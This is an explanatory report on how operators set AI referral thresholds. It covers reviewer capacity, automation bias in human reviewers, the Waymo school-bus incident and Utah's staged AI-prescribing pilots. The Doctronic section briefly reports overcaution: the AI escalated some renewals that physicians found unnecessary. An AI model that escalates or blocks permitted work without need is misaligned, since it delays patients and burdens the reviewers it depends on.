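On the busiest day, the fixed threshold leaves 360 cases undecided by the evening. The quota avoids the backlog, but the AI then decides 300 low-confidence cases that reviewers would normally take, which adds about 45 mistakes. A quota can also add mistakes on quiet days. On a holiday with only 3,000 cases, it would refer all 900 low- and medium-confidence cases and then 300 high-confidence ones, on which these reviewers make more mistakes than the AI does. A quota should therefore be a maximum.

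Quotas are also difficult in practice because the system can't identify the day's 1,200 lowest-confidence cases until the day is over. If it instead refers qualifying cases until the quota runs out, an uncertain case that arrives late in the afternoon gets no review.

A third option is to adjust the threshold to the length of the queue. The system might normally refer 12% of cases but stop referring medium-confidence cases whenever more than 100 cases are waiting. This drops the least valuable reviews first. On the day with 12,000 cases, leaving all 240 medium-confidence cases to the AI would add only about 7 mistakes. However, two identical cases an hour apart can be treated differently, so the operator should record the threshold used for each decision.

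### Weighing each case against the queue

Lykouris and Weng (2024) worked out a rule for fitting referrals to the reviewers available in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Their setting is social media, where reviewers can see only a tiny share of posts. In 2023, Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

In their model, the AI first decides whether to keep or remove a post, and its decision stands until a reviewer reaches the case. A wrong decision keeps doing harm while the post waits. The system refers a post if:

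weight × expected loss per hour × hours in view ≥ number of similar posts already waiting

The left side represents the harm a review could prevent, and the right side represents the delay one more case would cause for others. The weight sets how much prevented harm counts relative to that delay. Suppose the weight is 0.5, and the AI's decisions on one type of post cause an expected loss of 0.3 an hour for 100 hours. The left side is then 15, so the system refers a new post of this type only while 15 or fewer are waiting. If people stopped looking at such posts after 20 hours, the limit would be 3. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a post from the type with the longest queue, after adjusting for how quickly reviewers can decide each type.

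Lykouris and Weng tested the rule in a simulation with nine reviewers on duty four-fifths of the time and two for the rest. They compared it with five policies that ignored the queue. One of these adjusted its referrals using the arrival rates and staffing for every period, but its losses were still much higher than those of the queue-aware rule. A likely reason is that it referred just enough posts to fill the reviewers' time, which left them no spare time to clear the backlog created by random bursts of posts.

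They also proved how fast each policy's excess loss can grow as posts stay in view longer. Excess loss is the loss beyond that of an ideal system in which referred posts are reviewed immediately. For a system that refers everything or nothing, it can grow in proportion to the time posts stay in view. With the queue-aware rule, it grows only with the square root of that time, so posts that stay in view 100 times as long cause about 10 times the excess loss. No fixed rule of this type can improve on the square root in every setting.

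A queue-aware rule can prevent the AI from learning. In another simulation, 95% of posts of one type were harmful, but a version of the rule that had to learn from reviews never sent any posts of that type to a reviewer. Longer-lived posts of another type always had priority, so no review ever showed that the AI's decisions on the harmful type were wrong. Lykouris and Weng solved this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post whose review the AI could learn from.

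An operator who can reverse the AI's decisions later may not need a threshold. Lykouris and Weng describe a method from researchers at Meta that keeps all current posts in a pool. Each time a reviewer becomes free, the system picks the post where a review is likely to do the most good, based on the post's likely severity and future views. The number of reviews adjusts automatically to the number of reviewers. The method doesn't suit decisions that are hard to undo, such as releasing a payment.

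Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right and leave fallible ones to future work. If reviewers can make mistakes, the left side of the rule should include only the harm that a review would prevent.

### When the AI gets worse and the queue is full

An operator faces a harder choice if the AI becomes less reliable, for example because fraudsters have changed their methods. More cases then need a review, but the team is no larger than before. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, modelled this problem with a rule that refers a case if:

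expected cost of the AI's decision ≥ cost of the review + cost of the delay to other cases

Wang and Rachev call the last term the shadow price of capacity. It rises with the backlog, so as the queue gets longer, the confidence threshold should fall and the AI should keep more cases. When the AI becomes less reliable, the left side rises at any given stated confidence, which is a reason to raise the threshold and refer more. But a less reliable AI will also refer more cases in the near future, which raises the shadow price now and is a reason to lower the threshold. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold should rise if the first effect is stronger, as they expect it to be where errors do serious harm. Their model assumes that the operator knows at once when the AI has got worse.

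Some shortages of reviewers are too large to solve by changing the threshold. Wang and Rachev define a minimum safe workload as the average workload, over good and bad periods, from cases that the operator's safety standard does not allow the AI to decide. If this workload exceeds review capacity, the operator must either break the standard or let the queue grow without limit. Suppose the standard in the 10,000-case example required a review of every low- and medium-confidence case. The team would receive 3,000 cases a day but could review at most 1,440, so the backlog would grow by at least 1,560 a day. The operator would have to find more reviewers or accept fewer cases.

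Wang and Rachev's simulation is weaker evidence than their theory because the fixed threshold it used for comparison was a poor one. Ten tasks a minute arrived, with five reviewers available, and the cost of the AI's errors doubled during periods of low reliability. The average cost, apparently per minute, was 58.37 with the fixed threshold, 27.00 with a threshold that followed the queue, and 26.05 with one that also followed the AI's reliability. The fixed threshold left an average of only 0.22 tasks with the reviewers, waiting or in progress, so the reviewers were idle more than 95% of the time on average.

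A better fixed threshold would remove the moving threshold's advantage. The five reviewers each finish 1.2 tasks a minute, so together they can handle 6 a minute (the paper states 7.5). With the paper's other inputs, the standard queueing formula gives a cost of about 22.5 a minute for a fixed threshold that refers 45% of tasks, made up of 10.9 for AI errors, 9.0 for reviews and 2.6 for waiting. Both moving thresholds have a higher reported cost, yet the best moving threshold cannot be worse than a fixed one, because it can be held constant. The simulation therefore doesn't reliably estimate how much an operator would gain by moving the threshold. An operator considering a moving threshold should first compare it with a fixed one that makes full use of the team.

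### Sharing cases among individual reviewers

The rules above treat the team as a single pool, but reviewers differ in skill and availability. DeCCaF, the system from Alves and colleagues that predicts each reviewer's chance of error, assigns cases in batches, such as a day's worth. The operator enters how many cases each reviewer can take, and a solver searches for the assignment with the highest expected number of correct decisions within those limits.

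Assigning the whole batch together can give better results than sending each case to the best person available. Suppose that two analysts can take one case each, with these chances of being right:

| | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 95% | 90% |
| Case B | 90% | 60% |

If case A comes first and goes to analyst 1, who is better at both cases, case B has to go to analyst 2, and the expected number of right decisions is 1.55. The opposite assignment gives 1.80, because analyst 1's advantage is much larger on case B.

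In DeCCaF, the operator sets the capacity limits when assigning cases, not when training the model, so the system can adapt if a reviewer is ill. Alves and colleagues contrast this with methods that control workloads by fixing a penalty during training for sending cases to each reviewer. They also advise against training an AI to specialise in the cases it is expected to keep. Such an AI would be weakest on the cases it had to take over if reviewers were absent.

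Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Their main comparison method used separate error models and sent each case to the highest-scoring analyst who still had capacity. DeCCaF differed in both its error model and its assignment method, so the experiment doesn't show how much the joint assignment contributed. It also provides little evidence about the best referral rate, because the workloads were fixed in advance. In the basic set-up, the nine simulated analysts and the AI each decided a tenth of the fraud alerts.

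### When saved work reappears elsewhere

A referral system can reduce the total workload and still overload some staff. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used past mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services to estimate the workload if Google's AI replaced the second human reader in NHS breast screening. Warren and colleagues also studied this arrangement.

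| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human screening reads | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitration reads | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total, with an arbitration counted as five reads | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

The factor of five comes from an earlier study, in which an arbitration read took 132 seconds on average and a single read took 25 seconds. At that ratio, the additional arbitrations use up a fifth of the time saved on screening reads, and arbitration grows from 13% to 32% of all reading time.

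At some services, radiographers read mammograms but do not arbitrate. If such a service planned only from the 32% reduction in the total, it could have too little work for its radiographers and 60% more arbitration for a smaller group of senior staff. An operator should calculate capacity separately for each staff role.

Kelly and colleagues also used workload to set the AI's threshold when they ran it at two London services without letting it influence care. They based the initial thresholds on mammograms taken around 2016. After about two weeks, the AI had marked 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers then adjusted the thresholds, aiming for an AI recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's and fewer than 2.5 times the usual number of arbitrations. The AI's rates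 fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, compared with 4.7% for the human readers at both services, so the first service met the recall target and the second missed it by more than 3 points. A threshold that suits a team's capacity on old data can therefore produce far too many cases on new data, and a single correction may not be enough.

### Choosing between workloads

An operator can compare several ways of using the AI before choosing one. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study, which assessed 17 workflows on the mammograms of 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland. The researchers used a later version of the Hungarian clinic's AI. As in Hungary, senior readers reviewed mammograms that the AI had flagged but the usual readers had cleared. The researchers ran this review live and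 simulated the other workflows from the recorded decisions.

The table compares five of them with the usual double reading. "Extra check" means the additional review of flagged mammograms. "Replaces second reader" means only one person reads the mammogram if the AI agrees with that person's decision.

| Workflow | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check, looser threshold (live) | +11 | +11.3% | +6% |
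| Extra check, stricter threshold | +10 | +9.3% | +4% |
| Replaces second reader if both say "no recall" | no change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Replaces second reader on any agreement | −1 | −5.8% | −44% |
| Extra check (looser) and replaces second reader if both say "no recall" | +11 | −0.8% | −31% |

The last row is the workflow that de Vries and colleagues chose in advance as their main one. It uses part of the time saved on second readings to look for cancers that the usual readers missed. A service with a severe staff shortage might prefer the workflow in the third row, which saves another 6 percentage points of work but does not find the 11 extra cancers.

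For the extra check, the looser threshold flagged 1,345 mammograms and the stricter one 896. The additional 449 reviews found one cancer, similar to the pattern in Hungary. However, they involved less work than their number suggests. The panel spent a minute or less on about 90% of the flagged mammograms, often because an earlier mammogram showed that nothing had changed. The recorded times imply an average of at most 49 seconds, so 449 reviews would take a panel about 6 hours.

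The saving also depends on the size of the panel. The 31% in the last row assumes that one person reviews each flagged mammogram. With two people the saving falls to 25%, and with three to 19%. The AI could not process about 10% of the mammograms it received, and these still need two human readers. Including them would reduce the 31% to about 28%.

All the figures for replacing the second reader come from decisions that people made under their normal workload. Using them means assuming that readers would be just as accurate with fewer cases or a different mix, which ignores any effect of fatigue or haste.

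## How being sent a case changes the reviewer's judgement

On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without a crash. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

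The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. Someone who doubted either part would answer "no", and that answer would not show which part they doubted. Other traffic may also have influenced the agent. Three vehicles passed the bus after the Waymo car stopped, and a fourth passed before the agent answered. Someone who had just joined the scene could infer from the moving traffic that the signals were off. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that agents respond to requests from cars and do not watch them continuously. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars.

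These are only possibilities. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and its investigation could take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo says its cars can reject an agent's advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven driverless-vehicle companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. It says the car relied on the wrong answer, whereas the NTSB gives only the order of events.

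The car's software may also have contributed. Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses in autumn 2025, and Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes this to a software change. Cars that had stopped for a school bus could classify themselves as blocking it and drive on. Waymo had installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. Most of the violations known to NHTSA happened after that, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix in November 2026, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

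If the car would otherwise have stayed where it was, the review changed a right decision to a wrong one. One incident is not enough to establish how often this happens or why, but several experiments have measured how reviewers' accuracy changes with the information the system gives them.

### Telling reviewers that the AI was unsure

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people from Prolific to look for animals in photos taken by automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photos that an AI had referred. Twenty photos came with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers picked the photos so that the AI was right on exactly half.

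| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told of the referral | 58.4% right | about 56.4% right |
| Told of the referral | 61.9% right | about 58.9% right |

The right-hand column was calculated from the averages in the paper. People did better when they knew that the AI had deferred, and worse when they saw what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the note about the deferral made people concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people spent on each photo.

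The AI's prediction did more harm when it was wrong than good when it was right. Shown without the note, it lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on the photos the AI got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on the others. People already tended to agree with the AI where it was right, which left less room for improvement. With *m* as the AI's accuracy on the referred cases, showing the prediction helps if:

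*m* × (gain when the AI is right) > (1 − *m*) × (loss when the AI is wrong)

With these figures, the AI would have to be right on more than about 63% of the referred photos for showing its prediction to improve accuracy. It was right on 57.7% of them, so showing the prediction would have lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points in use, compared with 1.8 in the experiment. The AI's prediction is least worth showing on the cases it refers, because those are the ones where it is least accurate.

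The note may not have the same benefit in a working queue. In the experiment it appeared on only some photos, whereas a reviewer in a triage system knows that every case is a referral and may stop paying extra attention. Bondi and colleagues did not expect their results to hold across datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

### Missed treatments when the AI withholds its answer

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a clinical experiment that found a drawback only partly visible in overall accuracy. The 259 clinicians, recruited from hospitals in nine US states, each decided how to treat nine patients with acute respiratory failure, drawn from 45 real cases. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), each with its own treatment, and a patient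 can have any combination of them.

The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI's prediction for every possible cause, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some predictions. The researchers used the known diagnoses to list which predictions to withhold. The list included every wrong prediction and enough right ones to make up about 11% of it. The table covers only decisions for which the prediction was on this list.

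| | No AI | Prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the bad predictions removed nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce missed treatment. The clinicians treated 69% of the patients who needed a treatment when they worked without AI, but 58% after a deferral, so a hospital that had measured them only without AI would overestimate how many of these patients they would treat after a deferral. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

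Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Clinicians may take a missing prediction as a sign that the disease is absent, or they may think more readily of the causes for which they can see a prediction. The problem occurred even though clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm, before continuing, that the withheld prediction might be positive or negative. They also had to rate the likelihood of all three causes for every patient, so they could not skip the one without a prediction.

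Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests experience helps, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

The comparison with "no AI" is weaker than the comparison between the two AI groups because the cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the change. The AI also withheld only part of its answer, while many referral systems hand over the whole case.

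### Second readers who distrust the AI

Reviewers can also overrule the AI when it is right. In the arbitration study by Warren and colleagues, pairs of readers overruled the AI's recalls of 93 women who had cancer. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) examined this behaviour in an experiment where four radiologists acted as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The radiologists saw the suspicious areas that a first reader had marked, and could accept them, reject them or add others.

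The first reader was an AI for a random half of the cases and one of five radiologists for the rest. In a separately chosen random half, the second readers knew whether the marks came from an AI or a person. The table counts each breast separately and combines AI and human first readers.

| First reader's result | Number | Reversed by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
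| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | 55 (6%) |

Second readers accepted about half of the false alarms. They also rejected 13 correct findings, all of which came from the AI. Those rejections account for about half of the cancers missed after an AI first reading. Sensitivity was 85.2% with an AI first reader and 90.7% with a human one. Without those rejections, it would have been higher with the AI than with the human.

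Knowing who had made the marks helped second readers correct a first reader's mistakes, which they did in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. This knowledge does not seem to explain the rejected cancers, since seven of the 13 rejections happened when readers knew the source and six when they did not. Many of these cancers were small or subtle, and some of the AI's boxes may have fitted them poorly.

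When first readings by an AI and a person were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI's reading. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that second readers checked the AI more closely, but its mistakes may have been easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms over large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those over benign masses.

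The extra scrutiny did not make up for the AI's poorer performance. On its own, the AI had a specificity of 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers. Final accuracy was 80.8% after a first read by AI and 85.0% after one by a person. One of the paper's authors works for Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

These radiologists were experts at the task and had read a one-page summary of the AI's performance and typical mistakes. That may be why they were less inclined to follow the AI than the people who looked for animals in Bondi and colleagues' photos. The size of automation bias depends on the reviewers and on what they know about the AI, so an operator cannot estimate it from results on another system.

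### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared ways of helping reviewers with the cases an AI had referred. After the fact-checking experiment described earlier, they ran ten more, each with a separate group of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the other nine each had a different kind. The AI's output consisted of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning about each claim, a verdict and a confidence score, and the researchers varied which parts each group saw.

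The table shows the accuracy of single raters on the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence. The AI was right on 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the other two in its row. A chart in the paper gives 69.3% for unassisted raters, the figure used earlier, but the breakdown by whether the AI was right is consistent with 67.3%.

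Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed them, so they were much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Their overall improvement was not statistically significant. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also made raters significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. Showing only the evidence improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not measurably reduce it when the AI was wrong. The AI can reach a wrong verdict from useful sources, and raters who see only those sources can reach a different conclusion.

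By the gain formula, single raters without help would add 1.0 point to the accuracy of the whole system, and raters with evidence would add 1.9. An operator could therefore nearly double the benefit of referral by giving raters evidence, without changing the AI, the threshold or the staff.

Several other approaches did not work:

- Search results without selected quotes made no significant difference.
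- Two opposing AI arguments, one for each verdict, gave the lowest accuracy (64.9%), although this was not significantly worse than no help. The display was also twice as long as any other, so people may have ignored it.
- Warnings that the AI could be misleading appeared in several places, but people still relied on it too much.
- A bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy did not reduce over-reliance.

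To get the 91.3% total mentioned earlier, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only version with 264 people and took majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted votes in the first experiment. Evidence probably does not account for all of the difference, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so many of these raters had more practice than the first group.

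With practice, unassisted raters improved from 75.1% accuracy on all sentences in the first experiment to 82.7% in a later round. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the referred sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate than they were with no help. Referring sentences to practised raters without any help brought the whole system's accuracy to 90.3%.

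The results may not apply to current systems, because the assistant was a modified Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and the participants were not professional fact-checkers. But Shi and colleagues found similar over-reliance with newer models.

### Rare findings and lopsided queues

A reviewer's accuracy on one case can depend on the cases before it. In visual searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research on this prevalence effect, which appears when targets make up no more than about 10% of cases. Researchers have found it in laboratories, in simulated baggage screening by trained staff, and in real breast screening. When targets are rare, people also decide more quickly that nothing is there.

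Referral changes how common the target is among the cases a reviewer sees. In the mammograms that Bernstein and colleagues analysed, about 0.8% of cases were cancers. If the AI cleared the 75% of cases with the lowest risk, cancers would make up 2.2% of the rest. Given the prevalence effect, we would expect radiologists to miss a smaller share of the cancers they see, though cancer would still be rare. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, 39% of the women had cancer, so readers may have been more alert than they would be in ordinary screening.

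Pesenti and colleagues tested three standard referral methods on chest X-rays and found a similar shift. The task was to find collapsed lungs, which appeared in about 3% of the training cases. When the AI referred 10% of all cases, it referred 38% to 48% of the positive ones. If 3% of a hospital's cases were positive, 11% to 14% of the cases in the review queue would be positive.

An experiment with 226 participants tested whether a lopsided queue affects people's judgement. Each participant sorted 150 referred images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some saw a balanced set and others saw mostly one type. People with a lopsided set did worse on the common type, whichever it was, whereas the prevalence effect would predict more mistakes on the rarer type.

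The researchers tentatively suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt their own judgement after a long run of "smooth" galaxies, like students who change a right answer because they have already chosen "B" four times in a row. This does not overturn the earlier research, since sorting galaxies differs from searching for a small hidden target. But it means that an operator cannot predict from the mix alone which kind of mistake will increase. Telling reviewers roughly what mix to expect might help, but this experiment did not establish that.

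### Fatigue and time pressure

The best evidence here on fatigue is a 2020 study of 197 radiologists at mammography workshops. Their specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, according to Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. Mou et al. also found nine people in a large image-labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the project's attention checks. This is weaker evidence, because some large falls will occur by chance when many people take part.

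A fall of this size can change which cases an operator should refer. Suppose the reviewers in the 10,000-case example became 11 points less accurate by late morning. In the low-confidence group they would still be more accurate than the AI, by 64% to 60%. In the medium-confidence group their accuracy would drop from 88% to 77%, while the AI's stayed at 85%, so referring those cases would add mistakes, though it had prevented them earlier in the morning.

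Mou and colleagues propose a system that estimates a reviewer's current accuracy from whether their recent decisions were right, and refers fewer cases when that accuracy falls. In tests on photos, chest X-rays and hate speech, it did better than a system that ignored changes over time. The reviewers were simulated, however, and a real operator would have to check decisions quickly enough to detect a drop in accuracy that lasts only a morning. That is feasible for some image labels but not for cancers that take years to appear. Shorter sessions and breaks may be a simpler remedy.

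The effect of time pressure is harder to quantify because none of these experiments varied how much time reviewers had per case. Jain and colleagues told participants to favour quality over quantity, so their results come from fairly relaxed conditions. A team working at 95% of its capacity may do worse. An operator can check this by comparing accuracy on similar cases in busy and quiet hours.

### What to show, and when to ask first

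When the AI has low confidence in a case, it is sensible to start by showing the reviewer the case, any evidence the AI has found, with its sources, and the fact that the AI referred it. The AI's verdict and confidence score should stay hidden unless a test shows that they help. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the verdict helped most when it was right, so it could still be worth showing on cases where the AI is usually right and the reviewer only needs to check its verdict.

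The question needs equally careful wording. For the Austin bus, the system could have asked separately whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its lights were flashing or its stop arms were out. It could also offer "can't tell" as an answer and keep the car stopped when an agent chooses that answer. No experiment described here has tested these changes, but they would at least make a "no" unambiguous.

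If the reviewer will see the AI's verdict, it matters whether they see it before or after forming their own judgement. *Should I stay or should I show?* describes an experiment by Noti and Chen in which people predicted risk for defendants awaiting trial. They gave their own estimate first, and the system then showed the algorithm's score only if the score was likely to be more accurate. This produced better predictions than always showing the score. The experiment varied when the score appeared, so it does not show how much the independent estimate contributed by itself.

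An independent first answer is most useful in three situations:

- The reviewer is likely to be unsure. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, seeing the AI's prediction increased agreement with it by about 12 points when people had low confidence in their own judgement, and by about 5 points when they had high confidence.
- The AI may notice something the reviewer would overlook, as in mammography. The reviewer can read the image unaided, record a decision, and then look at the areas the AI has marked. Readers who want to reject a mark could have to give a reason, since rejected marks were a major source of missed cancers.
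- The operator needs to know how accurate reviewers are without the AI. Once they have seen its answer, their decisions no longer show this.

Asking the reviewer twice takes longer, so reviewers can handle fewer cases. It also makes little sense if the reviewer cannot answer without the AI's evidence, for example when checking a claim would mean repeating the AI's whole search.

When an AI withholds only part of its answer, the operator should count missed cases separately from false alarms. Reviewers may also need practice cases in which the withheld condition is present. Jabbour and colleagues think formal training could help, but they did not test it.

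The surest way to choose between two screens is to assign referred cases to them at random and compare how often reviewers are right. If reviewers are right about 70% of the time, detecting a 6-point difference takes roughly 900 cases per screen. A system that refers 1,200 cases a day would provide enough cases in two days. The operator would still need to establish the right answers, and to repeat the test once reviewers had gained experience.

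## Referral rates set by regulators, rollout stages and AI products

Operators do not always choose their own referral rate. A regulator can require physicians to approve an AI's first hundred prescriptions, a statute can require a doctor to review every insurance denial, and a coding tool can require its user's permission before each command. Such rates are usually set by a rule about who must decide rather than calculated from the harm from errors or the capacity for review.

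### Utah's prescribing pilots

Since 5 October 2026, an AI has been prescribing acne medicine in Utah. Patients of Nolla Health, a New York company, photograph their faces and fill in a medical history. The software scores the acne and picks one of eight topical medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah set aside its law requiring a licensed prescriber for this one-year pilot.

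The state had already allowed another company, Doctronic, to test an AI that renews existing prescriptions. Both pilots reduce human review in stages. The table draws on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and on the first contract with Doctronic, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

| | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) | Doctronic (renewals) |
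|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physicians check every prescription afterwards | Next 400 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Physicians check a sample | At least 10%, monthly | 5–10%, monthly |

In Nolla's first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with the physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no "hard stops", according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy or severe acne, that requires the AI to block the case or refer it to a physician. Doctronic's first contract listed similar measures but set no required scores.

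The state has since tightened Doctronic's first stage. The AI can renew about 190 drugs, so the first 250 patients might have included only one or two for each drug, and none for some. Each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

A service can also return to an earlier stage. In a pilot like Nolla's, a critical failure or severe adverse event pauses automated prescribing and returns the service to full review. A company that had cut its physicians' work to a 10% sample would then need about ten times as many reviews, and patients would have to wait unless it had physicians on call.

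### What 100 or 500 clean cases can rule out

If an AI makes a mistake in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* cases in a row contain no mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3 / *n*, the highest error rate that is still plausible after *n* cases without a mistake. The last column assumes that the reviewing physicians notice only 70% of the AI's mistakes.

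| Cases with no mistake found | Highest plausible error rate, perfect reviewers | Same, if reviewers notice 70% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Even if reviewers were perfect and found no errors in Nolla's first stage, the true rate could therefore still be 300 wrong prescriptions in every 10,000. That may be tolerable for acne creams, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would not be for a heart drug.

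The actual pass mark is looser than a clean run because it allows 5% disagreement. If the state applied it to 100 cases, an AI with a true agreement rate of 90% would pass about one time in 17. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla puts its AI's agreement with doctors in internal tests above 96%. An AI with a true rate of exactly 96% would fail about one time in five on 100 cases. Over 500 cases, the 90% AI would almost never pass.

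The rule on hard stops is strict, but 100 patients provide a weak test of it because only those with a hard stop count, and there may be few of them. If 10 of the first 100 have one and the AI catches all 10, it could still be missing up to 26% of patients with hard stops.

Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the first hundred patients are critically important, in addition to the more than 10,000 cases the company tested beforehand. The larger test can measure an error rate far more precisely, but real patients may upload poor photos or forget to mention a medicine. The first stage is better seen as a check for such problems than as a measure of how often the AI is wrong.

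### The physician as the standard

Results from the first five months of the Doctronic pilot show how much depends on the reviewers. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's percentages, which work out as follows for every 100 requests:

| AI's recommendation | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72 | about 66 | about 6 (wanted more information, such as lab results) |
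| Escalate to a physician | 28 | about 19 | about 9 (found the AI overcautious) |

The rollout stages affect only the 72 requests the AI would renew. If the AI keeps escalating at the same rate, 28% of requests will still go to a physician in the final stage. The state called the overcaution welcome in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

Physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals, which would fall short of the 95% that Nolla needs. But *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. If two physicians agree on only 91% of such cases, the AI would have to agree with physicians more often than they agree with one another to reach 95%. A failure might then reflect differences between physicians as much as mistakes by the AI.

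Agreement can also hide mistakes. The physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, a physician could approve the renewal without knowing about the symptom, and the case would count as agreement.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, but the state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care because a physician reviewed every refill. This again assumes a perfect reviewer, but the state also collects risk ratings of physicians' disagreements with the AI and has started an independent evaluation. According to the state's status page on the pilot, none of the disagreements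 reported in the first three months was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate". For Nolla, a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews.

### When every denial must go to a doctor

Some laws require human review of only one kind of answer. Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in effect since July 2026, a health insurer may not deny a claim as medically unnecessary, or refuse to authorise a treatment in advance, until its medical director has individually reviewed the denial. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

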